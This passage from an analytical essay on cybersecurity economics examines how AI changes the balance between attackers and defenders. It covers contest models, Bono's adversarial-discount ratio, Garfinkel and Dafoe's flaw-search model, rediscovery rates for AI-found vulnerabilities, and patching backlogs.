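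In all three situations, the firms would do best as a group if each spent 40. Connected firms spend too little, and firms that compete to avoid attack spend too much, even though the competing firms suffer fewer breaches.

Extra defence drives attackers away only when the firm's breach probability is below one half. Above one half, extra defence attracts more attack, as it did for a single firm that moves first. If the attacker's total effort were 200 instead of 20, each firm would spend 47, less than the 58 it would spend against a fixed attack of 100.

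Displacement also requires the attacker to have limited capacity. If the attacker could hire more help whenever an attack was profitable, it would attack each firm as much as was worthwhile, and one firm's defence would not affect the attack on the other. Hausken defends the assumption of fixed capacity by arguing that criminals cannot easily find other uses for their skills. Automation weakens that argument, because an attacker that can rent more computing power has less need to choose between victims.

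### Do firms spend too much on themselves and too little on each other?

In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono argues that firms overspend on private protection because it sends attackers elsewhere, and underspend on sharing information about attacks, which helps everybody. Shared information matters most for campaigns that no single firm can recognise from its own records.

The first half of the argument is better supported. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar showed in 2016 that firms can overinvest to divert an attacker who moves after them, as Lillethun and Sharma report, and Hausken's formula gives the same result for two firms. The example above does not support Bono's stronger claim that private defence is a zero-sum contest. When the first firm raised its defence from 40 to 60, the expected number of breaches across the two firms fell from 0.40 to 0.35, so the extra defence did more than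 divert attacks to the second firm.

The second half is an argument by analogy with other public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. Reporting an attack in useful detail might cost a firm 5 and save 1 for each of ten firms, including itself. The group would gain 5 overall, but the reporting firm would lose 4, so it keeps quiet. Bono's equations describe one defender, and he acknowledges that he has not derived the combined result from a model with many. He suggests that large security platforms could help, since they can gather information from many organisations.

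Sharing information may also change how much firms spend on their own protection, but economists disagree about whether spending would rise or fall. Hausken describes a 2003 model by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn in which firms that share information have less reason to invest in security. Gal-Or and Ghose found the opposite in 2005, mainly because in their model better security and more sharing also attract customers. If Gordon and his colleagues are right, more sharing would reduce overspending among firms that compete to avoid attack but worsen free riding among connected firms.

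A government that made firms take account of each other's losses would not always reduce their costs. Lillethun and Sharma compare one central defender with separate owners who each protect one surface of a cluster and bear an equal share of the loss. They assume the owners can coordinate on when to defend. With two surfaces, an attacker's gain of 100 and a total loss of 500, protection and expected losses together come to 200 under central defence and 300 under separate owners.

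If the total loss is only 150, central defence costs 150 and separate owners pay 136. The separate owners suffer more breaches but spend much less, because their weaker defence also leads the attacker to spend less. Lillethun and Sharma therefore favour common security standards for critical infrastructure with few surfaces, and warn that applying those standards to less important systems could cost more than it saves.

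## What sets the threshold when both sides use AI?

Attackers can use AI to strengthen every attack and to learn to evade a firm's particular defence. *The Adversarial Discount* includes both effects in one contest success function. Its author, James Bono, is an economist in Microsoft's Security division, according to his company profile page. Bono asks when one more unit of attack changes the breach probability by more than one more unit of defence, meaning that the marginal effort ratio *R* is above 1. In his model, the answer depends largely on how well a defender connects warning signs from different parts of its network.

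### Two effects of attacker AI

In this model *a* and *d* count only investment in AI, and p₀ is the breach probability before either side has invested. The breach function is

p = p₀h(a) / [p₀h(a) + (1 − p₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

It is easier to read as odds:

odds of a breach = p₀/(1 − p₀) × h(a)/(1 + δ(a)ds)

The function h(a) is the amplification effect. It starts at 1 and rises with diminishing returns as the attacker's AI grows, whether or not the defender has any AI. The function δ(a) is the effect of each unit of defensive AI. It starts at δ₀ and falls as the attacker's AI grows. The letter *s* stands for signal, the information about attacks available to the defender's AI.

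The "adversarial discount" of the title is the share of the defence's effectiveness that the attacker has removed, 1 − δ(a)/δ₀. Bono argues that it arises because attackers aim their AI at whatever the defender has deployed. They invest in evasion if the defender is good at detection, and trigger a flood of alerts if the defender is good at sorting them. A defender can use AI to attack its own systems and repair the weaknesses it finds. Bono expects this to shrink the discount but not remove it, because the defender has to make each repair without disrupting the business.

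As an illustration, suppose p₀ = 0.2, δ₀ = 1 and s = 2, with h(a) = √(1 + a) and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a). Two units of defensive AI lower the odds of a breach from 1:4 to 1:20, a probability of 0.048. If the attacker then invests 3 units, amplification doubles the odds, which alone would raise the probability to 0.09. But the same 3 units also cut δ to a quarter, so the defence now divides the odds by 2 instead of 5. The breach probability returns to 0.20, its level before either side invested in AI.

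### Why R rises with the defender's own spending

A small change in the logarithm of the odds changes *p* by p(1 − p) times as much, whichever side causes it. That factor therefore cancels out of *R*, and only the effects on the log odds matter. One more unit of attack raises the log odds by

h′/h + |δ′|ds/(1 + δds)

and one more unit of defence lowers them by

δs/(1 + δds)

Dividing the first by the second gives

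R = h′(1 + δds)/(hδs) + |δ′|d/δ

The first term comes from stronger attacks. The second, which Bono calls the erosion premium, comes from wearing down the defence, so it is zero when there is no defensive AI. Both terms grow with *d*.

The growth is easiest to see before the attacker has any AI. Let α be the initial slope of h, and let δ(a) = δ₀/(1 + βa), the form Bono uses for illustration, where β measures how fast the defence erodes. At a = 0,

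R = α/(δ₀s) + (α + β)d

In the example α = 0.5 and β = 1, so R = 0.25 + 1.5d. A third of the increase is due to α and would occur even if the attacker could not erode the defence. This part reflects the diminishing returns to defence found in the simpler ratio form.

| Attack AI | Defence AI | Breach probability | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 3.25 |
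| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Bono warns that a defender's initial advantage can erode as its investment grows. This is true of the next unit of spending, but the defender with the highest *R* in the table is also the safest. With these functions, *R* passes 1 exactly when the defence has halved the odds of a breach. A defender who stopped buying AI to keep *R* below 1 would therefore give up protection.

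More defence can still provoke attackers into adopting AI. In the example, the attacker's first small investment raises the breach probability at a rate of 8 percentage points per unit when the defender has no AI. The rate rises to almost 10 points against a defence of 0.5, because the attacker now has defensive AI to evade, and then falls to 6 against a defence of 2. Bono uses the initial rise to explain how the arms race began. AI used to carry a large fixed cost, and attackers adopted it only once defenders had deployed enough AI to be worth evading. Bono gives no data for this history. He also puts the fixed cost at about zero today, so attackers now use AI whatever the defender does.

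### The starting ratio

Most firms have many attack surfaces to watch. Bono assumes that a defender's capacity to process signals thins out as the number of surfaces *N* grows, leaving s/Nᵖ for each, where the exponent, written ρ from here on, lies between 0 and 1. Correlation can make up for this. An odd email and a login from an unfamiliar country may each look harmless, but together they suggest a stolen password. If a fraction γ of the signal on each surface also helps on every other surface, the effective signal per surface is

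(s/N^ρ) × [1 + γ(N − 1)]

Substituting this for *s* in the formula for *R*, and setting both sides' AI investment to zero, gives the starting ratio:

R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

It has six ingredients:

- α is the potency of attack AI, the proportional rise in the odds of a breach per unit when the attacker starts to invest.
- N is the number of attack surfaces.
- ρ is the rate at which the signal thins out. It is near 1 if a fixed team of analysts has to read every alert, and near 0 if automated systems can take on another surface cheaply.
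- δ₀ is the effectiveness of defensive AI before attackers have adapted to it.
- s is the breadth of the signal, which depends on how much of its network the defender monitors.
- γ is the correlation between surfaces, from 0 for none to 1 if a signal is as useful elsewhere as on its own surface.

Bono treats *N*, δ₀, *s* and γ as under the defender's control. Progress in frontier AI drives α, and ρ depends on the technology for processing signals.

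With α = 0.5, δ₀ = 1, s = 2, ρ = 1 and ten surfaces, R₀ is 2.5 without correlation (γ = 0), about 1.3 at γ = 0.1 and 0.25 at γ = 1. Raising γ from 0 to 0.1 lowers R₀ by more than raising it from 0.1 to 1.

| Surfaces | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25.00 | 2.29 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

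Without correlation (γ = 0), R₀ reaches 1 at four surfaces. At γ = 0.1 it reaches 1 at six, and at γ = 0.25 or higher it never does. When ρ = 1, R₀ approaches α/(δ₀sγ) as the number of surfaces grows, so a correlation of at least α/(δ₀s) keeps R₀ below 1 for a network of any size.

The result depends heavily on ρ. If ρ = 0, R₀ stays at 0.25 for any number of surfaces even without correlation, so there is no disadvantage for correlation to remove. Bono treats ρ = 1 as the cautious benchmark and links it to scarce analyst time. But saving analyst time is a main purpose of defensive AI, so wider use should lower ρ and make correlation matter less.

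Risk can change even when R₀ stays constant. In the earlier weakest-link example, ten independent surfaces with a breach probability of 0.05 each gave an overall probability of 0.40. If those are the baseline figures here, the starting risk is 0.40 whether R₀ is 2.5 or 0.25, because neither side has used AI yet. The next table shows what happens when the defender deploys 2 units of AI and the attacker deploys none.

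| Surfaces | No AI | Defence AI of 2, γ = 0 | Defence AI of 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Correlation helps the defender a good deal, but a fully correlated network of 100 surfaces is still far easier to breach than one with ten. According to Bono's abstract, full correlation "completely" neutralises the attacker's advantage from extra surfaces, which is true of R₀ but not of the breach probability.

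Correlation enters the breach function only by multiplying *d*. With ten surfaces, raising γ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the breach probability as much as buying 90 per cent more defensive AI, and raising it to 1 is equivalent to buying ten times as much. The better investment is whichever achieves the same reduction more cheaply. Bono's model has a price for *d* but none for γ, which it treats as an architectural choice the defender has already made, so it cannot show that correlation is the better investment.

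### Does the arms race settle?

Bono lets both sides choose their AI investment and proves that at most one equilibrium has both of them investing if √(h(a)/δ(a)) is strictly concave, meaning that it rises by less and less as attacker AI grows. This holds if h has diminishing returns and δ falls no faster than 1/(1 + βa). The second condition means that the amount of defensive AI needed to produce a given effect grows at most linearly with the attacker's AI. Exponential erosion fails this condition, and Bono notes that it can produce several equilibria.

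The proof has a gap because it substitutes the defender's best reply into the attacker's payoff before maximising. That describes an attacker who moves first and anticipates the response, whereas in a simultaneous contest the attacker takes the defence as given. The conclusion still holds for erosion of the form 1/(1 + βa), but it needs a different argument. Along the defender's best replies, *R* falls steadily as the attacker's AI increases. The stakes and unit costs fix *R* at any equilibrium where both sides invest, as they did in the earlier contests, so there can be at most one such equilibrium.

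For the same reason, correlation cannot change *R* at such an equilibrium, but it does lower the breach probability. On a single surface, for a given amount of attacker AI, the defender's best reply leaves a breach probability proportional to 1/√*s*. Quadrupling the signal *s* therefore halves the risk rather than quartering it, because the defender responds to the better signal by spending less on defence.

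A second result is that the race reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point, provided there is only one equilibrium and each side keeps moving gradually towards its best reply. A defender who starts late ends up in the same position as one who starts early, but suffers more breaches on the way. Bono describes three patterns, which depend on the rate of erosion. When erosion is slow, attackers abandon AI once the defence is moderately strong. At intermediate rates, both sides invest, possibly after overshooting. When erosion is fast, both invest heavily and *R* stays high.

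But an equilibrium need not exist. In the single-surface example, suppose a unit of AI costs 1 on both sides, and a breach would lose the defender 900 and gain the attacker 50. If the attacker has no AI, the defender wants about 10 units. The attacker's best response is to buy about 8, since small amounts achieve little against a strong defence. The defender then wants almost 50, at which point the attacker gives up AI, the defender cuts back to 10, and the cycle repeats. Overly decisive contests have the same problem. Bono's simulations converged in every case they covered, but they did not cover attacker's stakes below one eighth of the defender's, and here the attacker's stake is one eighteenth.

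Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a different kind of arms race and reach a less reassuring conclusion. In their model, attack capability grows in proportion to its current size, and the defender's accumulated prevention slows or reverses that growth. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate, while attackers open new weaknesses in proportion to their capability. If the defender removes 10 weaknesses a month and each unit of attack capability opens 2 a month, the two rates balance at a capability of 5. Attack capability shrinks towards zero if it is below 5 and enough prevention is already in place, but if it is above 5 and there is too little prevention, weaknesses appear faster than the defender can remove them and attack capability grows without limit.

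The two models differ because only Bono's limits investment. Bono's attacker stops investing when the next unit would cost more than it brings in. Nagaraj and Lee's equations for this race have no such limit, so being ahead can widen the lead further. Neither paper fits its parameters to data. Bono's limit is reasonable for criminals who weigh costs against returns, but less so for a state, or where attackers get better AI simply because AI developers keep improving it.

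### Pushing attackers towards simpler attacks

Attackers also decide how complex to make an attack. One that moves through email, logins and cloud storage can be more potent than one confined to email, but it leaves traces in more places. Bono assumes that the correlation a defender achieves is the smaller of what the attack's traces allow and what the defender's systems can detect. Above a critical level of detection capacity, the complex attack is worth less to the attacker than the simple one, so the attacker switches. Bono calls this level a deterrence threshold, although the attacker does not stop attacking.

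A firm has four surfaces, each with a baseline breach probability of 5 per cent. It has 2 units of defensive AI, with s = 2 and ρ = 1, and the example ignores erosion. A complex attack targets all four surfaces and doubles the odds of a breach on each. A simple attack raises the odds on one surface by half and costs 10 less. The attacker gains 100 from a breach. The complex attack succeeds 19 per cent of the time without correlation and 8 per cent with full correlation, while the simple attack succeeds 1.6 per cent of the time. The attacker switches to the simple attack when γ reaches about 0.46, and the breach probability then drops from 12 to 1.6 per cent.

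That drop is too large, because Bono's derivation assigns the defender's whole signal to the single surface under attack. A defender watching four surfaces would have only a quarter of its signal on each. With that correction, the simple attack succeeds 3.8 per cent of the time, and the attacker switches earlier, at a γ of about 0.26.

Bono infers from the threshold that firms should invest in correlation decisively instead of in small steps. The example does not support this, because raising γ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the complex attack's chance of success by 2 percentage points, well before the attacker switches. Later steps of the same size cut it by less.

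Bono also comes close to assuming that the threshold exists. Bono requires the complex attack to be the better choice at zero correlation and the worse one at the highest correlation its traces allow. Its advantage changes continuously between those two points, so it must cross zero somewhere. An attacker with more at stake may never meet the second condition. If the gain in the example were 1,000, the complex attack would be worth its extra cost even at full correlation. Bono, with states in mind, expects such attackers to stay but simplify their methods. In this example, they would keep using the complex attack.

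### What it would take to use the ratio

Both sides already use AI, so R₀ is out of date and a defender needs *R* at current levels of investment. Correlation affects only part of *R*. In the ten-surface example with β = 1, a defence of 2 and no attacker AI, *R* is 5.5 without correlation and 3.25 with it. Even with full correlation, *R* stays below 1 only while the defence is less than half a unit.

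The threshold of 1 also depends on the choice of units. Bono measures AI investment in abstract units of intensity, so the amount of AI in one unit of attack is arbitrary. Doubling that amount would double α and R₀. Without correlation, the ratio would then reach 1 at two surfaces instead of four, even though neither the firm nor its attackers had changed. Measuring both sides' effort in dollars would solve this problem but could change whether the ratio is above or below 1. If a unit of attack AI cost a tenth as much as a unit of defensive AI, an R₀ of 0.25 would become 2.5 per dollar.

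Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured something close to the defender's side of the ratio. In the study, 167 professional analysts sorted reported emails into malicious and harmless, some with the help of a Microsoft AI agent. Those who had the agent's help identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About five sixths of the gain came from the agent sorting the queue, which let analysts skip the emails it judged harmless. To use this result in the model, we would still need to know how much the odds of a breach fall when analysts sort emails faster.

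The trial also gives slight evidence of the erosion effect. When the experimenters gave malicious emails a false "harmless" verdict, analysts who saw the verdict missed 46 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working without AI. In normal use the product closes emails it judges harmless without showing them to anybody, so an attacker who learned to fool the agent would gain more from a firm that relied on it. But the trial gives no estimate of β, because the experimenters assigned the false verdicts themselves and did not test whether an attacker could cause them.

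The model largely leaves out the supply-chain compromises described earlier, and better measurements of its parameters would not change that. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of breaches involved a third party. This figure is a rough upper bound on how common such compromises are, since many third-party breaches do not spread automatically from supplier to customer.

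### The case for large platforms

Bono concludes that the structure of information matters more than the scale of investment, which strengthens the case for large security platforms. That conclusion suits Bono's employer, Microsoft, which markets a security platform that connects signals across user identities, devices, email, applications and cloud systems (Microsoft, 2026). In its material on digital threats, Microsoft calls the sharing and correlation of threat intelligence one of the most powerful variables under a defender's control. Bono's profile also lists the market for security products among the subjects of the job. This doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to look hard at the modelling choices that favour platforms, especially the decision to leave out the costs of correlation.

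One drawback of sharing AI defences is that they can fail together. Nagaraj and Lee point out that AI monitors built on the same foundation model tend to make the same mistakes. If ten monitors make independent errors, averaging their readings cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single monitor's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to 0.37 of a single monitor's, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 0.3. A shared system is also a more valuable target. If the attacker's prize grows with the number of firms that depend on the system but the cost of attacking it does not, the system becomes the best target once enough firms use it.

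Bono's γ captures the benefit of connecting signals but not the damage when the system that connects them fails. Neither paper settles the size of these two effects, which is an empirical question. A firm could reduce the shared weakness by correlating signals from several vendors' tools, but making those tools work together takes money and staff, an expense that Bono's model sets to zero.

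## If both sides double their effort, who gains?

Better AI can make attackers and defenders more productive at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open which side benefits more, since both can use the same skill at finding software flaws. The ratio form can't settle the question because it assumes scale invariance. If both sides have the same exponent, neither gains when both double their effort.

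Under the difference form, doubling both efforts helps whichever side is ahead. If the form has no added constant, the doubling squares the odds of a breach. In the running example, the odds fall from about 1:4 to 1:16, and the breach probability from 0.20 to 0.06. If the attacker had been ahead at 4:1, the odds would have risen to 16:1.

Suppose both sides raise their effort by 1 per cent, so the attacker adds a/100 and the defender adds d/100. In every form, the breach probability rises if *a* times the marginal effect of attack is larger than *d* times the marginal effect of defence. Proportional growth therefore helps the attacker when the marginal effort ratio *R* is above d/a, whereas one extra unit on each side helps the attacker when *R* is above 1. In the ratio form, *R* always equals d/a, so proportional growth leaves the breach probability unchanged.

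| Form | p with a = 10, d = 40 | p with a = 20, d = 80 | R before doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, *m* = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Ratio, defence head start of 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 5 |
| Ratio, defence set-up cost of 10 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 3 |
| Race with a three-month deadline | 0.14 | 0.18 | 9 |
| Difference, both *k* = 0.046 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1 |

Here d/a is 4. The attacker gains in the two rows where *R* is above 4 and loses in the two where it is below 4. In the race with a deadline, faster searching leads to more discoveries before the deadline, and the attacker makes a fifth of the extra ones.

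### A limited number of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. Political scientists had often described that balance as a fixed ratio. If a state needs $3 million to defeat a defence worth $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A fixed ratio implies that $6 million is just enough to defeat a defence worth $2 million, but this need not be true. An army can march around a wall that covers only half a border, so the money spent on the second half of the wall buys far more protection than the money spent on the first.

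They therefore propose two measures, both of which can change with the level of defence:

- Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attack that achieves a chosen level of success.
- Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does when the defender invests a fixed multiple of the attacker's effort.

Higher values favour the attacker. In the simplest ratio form, both measures stay constant.

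Garfinkel and Dafoe then model the search for zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has *K* flaws, and both sides search at random and independently. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and nobody adds new flaws during the search. The attacker finds *a* flaws, of which the defender has missed a share (K − d)/K, so the expected number of zero days is

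a(K − d)/K

for efforts up to *K*. The next table applies this to a system with 10 flaws. The third column adds the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day, if each side finds exactly as many flaws as its effort. *R* here compares the effects of attack and defence on the expected number of zero days.

| Effort on each side | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one | R |
|---|---|---|---|
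| 2 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, growth on both sides helps the attacker, because two people who each find a few flaws rarely find the same ones. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws. One more unit of attack adds (K − d)/K zero days and one more unit of defence removes a/K, so the ratio of the two effects is R = (K − d)/a. With equal efforts, R equals 1 and the number of zero days peaks when each side has found half the flaws. If the defender searches four times as hard as the attacker, the number still peaks when the defender has found half the flaws, but R is then d/a = 4.

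A system with a low *R* can still be unsafe. At an effort of 8, extra defence has four times the effect of extra attack, but the attacker almost certainly still has a way in. If one flaw is enough for a breach, nearly all the benefit of defence comes from finding the last flaw or two.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasions, and give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

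- *Local defence superiority:* a defender who fully covers one point of attack makes it nearly useless to the attacker.
- *Defensive saturation:* with enough investment, the defender fully covers every point.
- *Gap exploitation:* at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has neglected.
- *Aggregative success:* the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one of them.

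Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If *D* interceptors are shared equally among *A* missiles, and each interceptor hits with probability *P*, the expected number of missiles that get through is *A*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). Doubling both *A* and *D* doubles this number, however large they already are. Phishing, where attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords, seems closer to missiles than to software flaws, because an attacker can always write another email. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that buying stolen passwords or deceiving staff may be cheaper than developing a zero day, so even removing every flaw from a system might not prevent a breach.

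### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

In the model, the defender already knows a share d/K of whatever the attacker finds. This share, the rediscovery rate, measures the defender's progress. When it is below one half, growth in effort on both sides still favours attack.

Before AI tools, the rediscovery rate seems to have been low. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites an estimate of 4.6 per cent for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, and a similar one for Firefox. It also cites an older range of 1 to 9 per cent, which a later study considered too low, and finds that people rediscover severe flaws more often than minor ones. These figures probably understate the overlap, because when a vendor fixes a flaw within weeks, a second person has little time to report it. At a rate of 5 per cent, doubling both efforts would raise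 the number of zero days by 89 per cent.

The flaws that AI tools find overlap much more. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software twice each on the same production code. They confirmed 265 security flaws. The best combination found 160 of them over its two runs, and only 38 were found by just one model. For each combination, the flaws found in both runs made up between 35 and 83 per cent of those found in either. If both runs find equally many flaws, each run finds 52 to 91 per cent of the flaws the other finds. A defender who ran the same tool as the attacker would therefore already know about at least half of the flaws the attacker found.

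An attacker can reduce the overlap by choosing a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured this effect for errors in general rather than security flaws. Sessions with the same model shared 52 to 62 per cent of their combined findings, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for sessions with different models. By the same conversion, a second model would still repeat 54 to 63 per cent of the first one's findings.

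Cheap models can also find many of the flaws that a specialised system has found. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on code containing 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had discovered with AI. After four attempts, the best model had found 65 and the worst 38. The researchers, who work for AISLE, told the models which files to examine, so a defender searching a whole program would probably do worse. Eleven flaws were missed by all ten models when they had extra background on the code, and nine of those were in programs written in C, which is used for much basic internet software.

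Reports from software maintainers suggest the same. Lang (2026), a Red Hat engineer, described independent groups with AI tools reporting the same flaw before it was made public. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. In the model, doubling both efforts leaves the number of zero days unchanged when the rediscovery rate is one third. But the Samba figure combines reports from many groups, and nobody knows how closely the bugs criminals find resemble the ones that are reported.

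Overlap can be high even when defenders have not found most of the flaws, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws, which each side finds with probability 0.9, and 50 hard ones, which each side finds with probability 0.1. On average, each side finds half the flaws, and the defender knows 82 per cent of those the attacker finds. The attacker has 9 zero days on average, compared with 25 if each side found every flaw with probability 0.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that correlated discoveries favour the defender.

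If both sides now keep doubling their search, the number of zero days falls from 9 to 8, rises to 11 and then 12, and falls back to 8. It first falls because the easy flaws run out, then rises because of the hard ones. A defender who saw only the first fall might wrongly conclude that the worst was over. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found a similar split between easy and hard finds when it repeated identical AI scans five times. Of the reports that matched a conventional scanner's results, 85 per cent appeared in all five scans, compared with 14 per cent of the other reports, some of which may have been false alarms.

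*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, models a search that slows down as the easier flaws run out. It uses a power law for the rate of discovery, which can be written C·t^(−α), where *C* is roughly the initial rate and α measures how much harder each flaw is to find than the last. If a search starts at 10 flaws a week and the rate is added up from the first week onwards, α = 2 gives 9 flaws by week 10 and only one more after that, however long the search continues. With α = 0.5, the total is 43 by week 10 and 180 by week 100.

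CSET concludes that faster searching helps defenders, who can remove flaws before release, but that more creative searching, with a lower α, may hurt them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, creativity raises *K*, the number of flaws within reach. If each side's effort is 8, a new AI model that raised *K* from 10 to 40 would increase the expected number of zero days from 1.6 to 6.4. The defensive phase can therefore end whenever a better AI model appears.

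The flaws show little sign yet of running out. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that duplicate reports have become common at curl, a widely used data transfer program, because several people run the same tools on it. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, yet the rate of reports has not slowed.

### New flaws and slow fixes

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model has no new code, and a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Neither is true in practice. The race with a random replacement date can include both. Suppose 100 new flaws a year enter a product, and the owner replaces the code that contains each one after a year on average, so r = 1. The attacker finds each flaw at a rate of *x* per year and the defender at a rate of *y*. A flaw becomes a zero day with probability x/(x + y + r) and stays one for 1/(y + r) years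 on average, so at any time the attacker has about

100x/[(x + y + r)(y + r)]

zero days. This gives the second column of the table. The other two columns count every flaw that the attacker knows and can still use against a particular firm, including flaws that the defender has found but the firm has not fixed.

| Search rate on each side | Firm installs fixes at once | Firm takes five weeks on average | Firm never installs fixes |
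|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 18 | 41 |
| 2 | 13 | 16 | 67 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 10 | 91 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 99 |

New flaws do not remove the rise and fall, although the number of zero days never quite reaches zero. New flaws matter more if AI also speeds up the writing of code. If AI doubled the number of new flaws a year, every figure in the table would double. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) finds that each AI model tends to repeat its own flaws in the programs it writes, which helps both sides guess where to look.

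Slow fixes hurt the defensive phase more. In the third column, the attacker's stock levels off at about 9 because the delay sets a lower limit, as it did in the race for a single flaw. More searching cannot lower that level, but installing fixes five times as fast would bring it down to about 2. Slow fixes also remove the benefit of overlap between the two sides, because the attacker can keep exploiting the flaws both have found until the defender repairs them.

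Most exploited flaws are in this category. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites a count of 884 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had used about 29 per cent of them by the day they were made public, and the first known attacks on the rest came later.

In CSET's summary of its models, about 80 per cent of flaws already have a fix on the day of disclosure, so writing fixes faster would achieve little. Getting people to install fixes five times as fast would cut the peak number of exposed flaws by about a quarter. CSET also gives a "400 percent" fall in exposed computers after 100 days. A fall can't exceed 100 per cent, so this presumably means a reduction by a factor of four or five.

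That analysis starts at disclosure, but AI has since created a backlog of flaws waiting to be disclosed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's AI to search widely used software for flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count for 22 May 2026 as 1,596 flaws disclosed to open-source projects and 97 known to be patched. Five months into the project, according to the security firm VulnCheck, only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8 per cent had been fixed. VulnCheck counted just two duplicates, but this is weak evidence about overlap because nine tenths of the findings were unreported.

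People are the main constraint. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours or days to assess, although the repair is usually quick. AI can write repairs too, but *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research in which about half of them failed. Rushing to install fixes can also disrupt systems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations in November 2026 to such a rush.

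KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites one count in which the number of publicly disclosed flaws rose from 48,150 in 2025 to 97,664 by 14 November 2026. This shows that people are finding more flaws, but not whether fewer remain. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that the number of attackers using a flaw can multiply while it remains open. Suppose it grows at a rate *g*, the defender finds the flaw at a rate *y*, and users then fix it at a rate *z*. In a simple version of such a model, the expected number of attackers by the time of the fix is

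y/(y − g) × z/(z − g)

times the initial number, and it is finite only if both *y* and *z* are greater than *g*. With g = 1 and a total of 6 to divide between *y* and *z*, an equal split gives a factor of 2.25, while 1.5 and 4.5 give about 3.9. With 1 and 5 there is no limit. The paper's own models lead to the same advice, which is to balance discovery and patching, because the slower of the two determines the result. In its numerical example, AI makes discovery the bottleneck. Glasswing's backlog suggests that patching is the bottleneck at present.

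Some who search for flaws do not want them fixed. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can report it, which protects both, or keep it secret for attacks. If secrecy does not harm the public, both states keep every flaw they find secret. If the two are equally skilled and the public harm is more than a third of the value of a secret flaw, one state reports the flaws it finds and the other does not. Both states reporting can be an equilibrium only if the harm cancels the whole advantage of secrecy. Doubling the budget of an agency that both attacks and defends may therefore strengthen only the attack side.

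### Organisations that do not invest

The last column of the table describes a firm that never installs fixes. More searching by both sides only harms this firm, raising the number of usable flaws from 9 to 99. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many organisations are close to this position. These organisations, which they call "trailing-edge", run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

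Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have made sense until now. Skilled attackers were scarce, vulnerable firms were plentiful, and most of those firms were not worth an expert's time. AI that does the expert's work removes this protection because it makes small targets cheap to attack. Murphy and Stone also note that firms tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack, so many will start to invest only after a breach.

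Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in patching a program as one defender. This objection is compatible with their argument, but it shows that the firms in that group can fare very differently. A vendor's fix makes customers who update safer, but it can also reveal the flaw to attackers, and Bagnall notes that AI makes it easier to turn a published fix into a working attack. Customers who have not updated can therefore face their greatest danger during the defensive phase for those who have.

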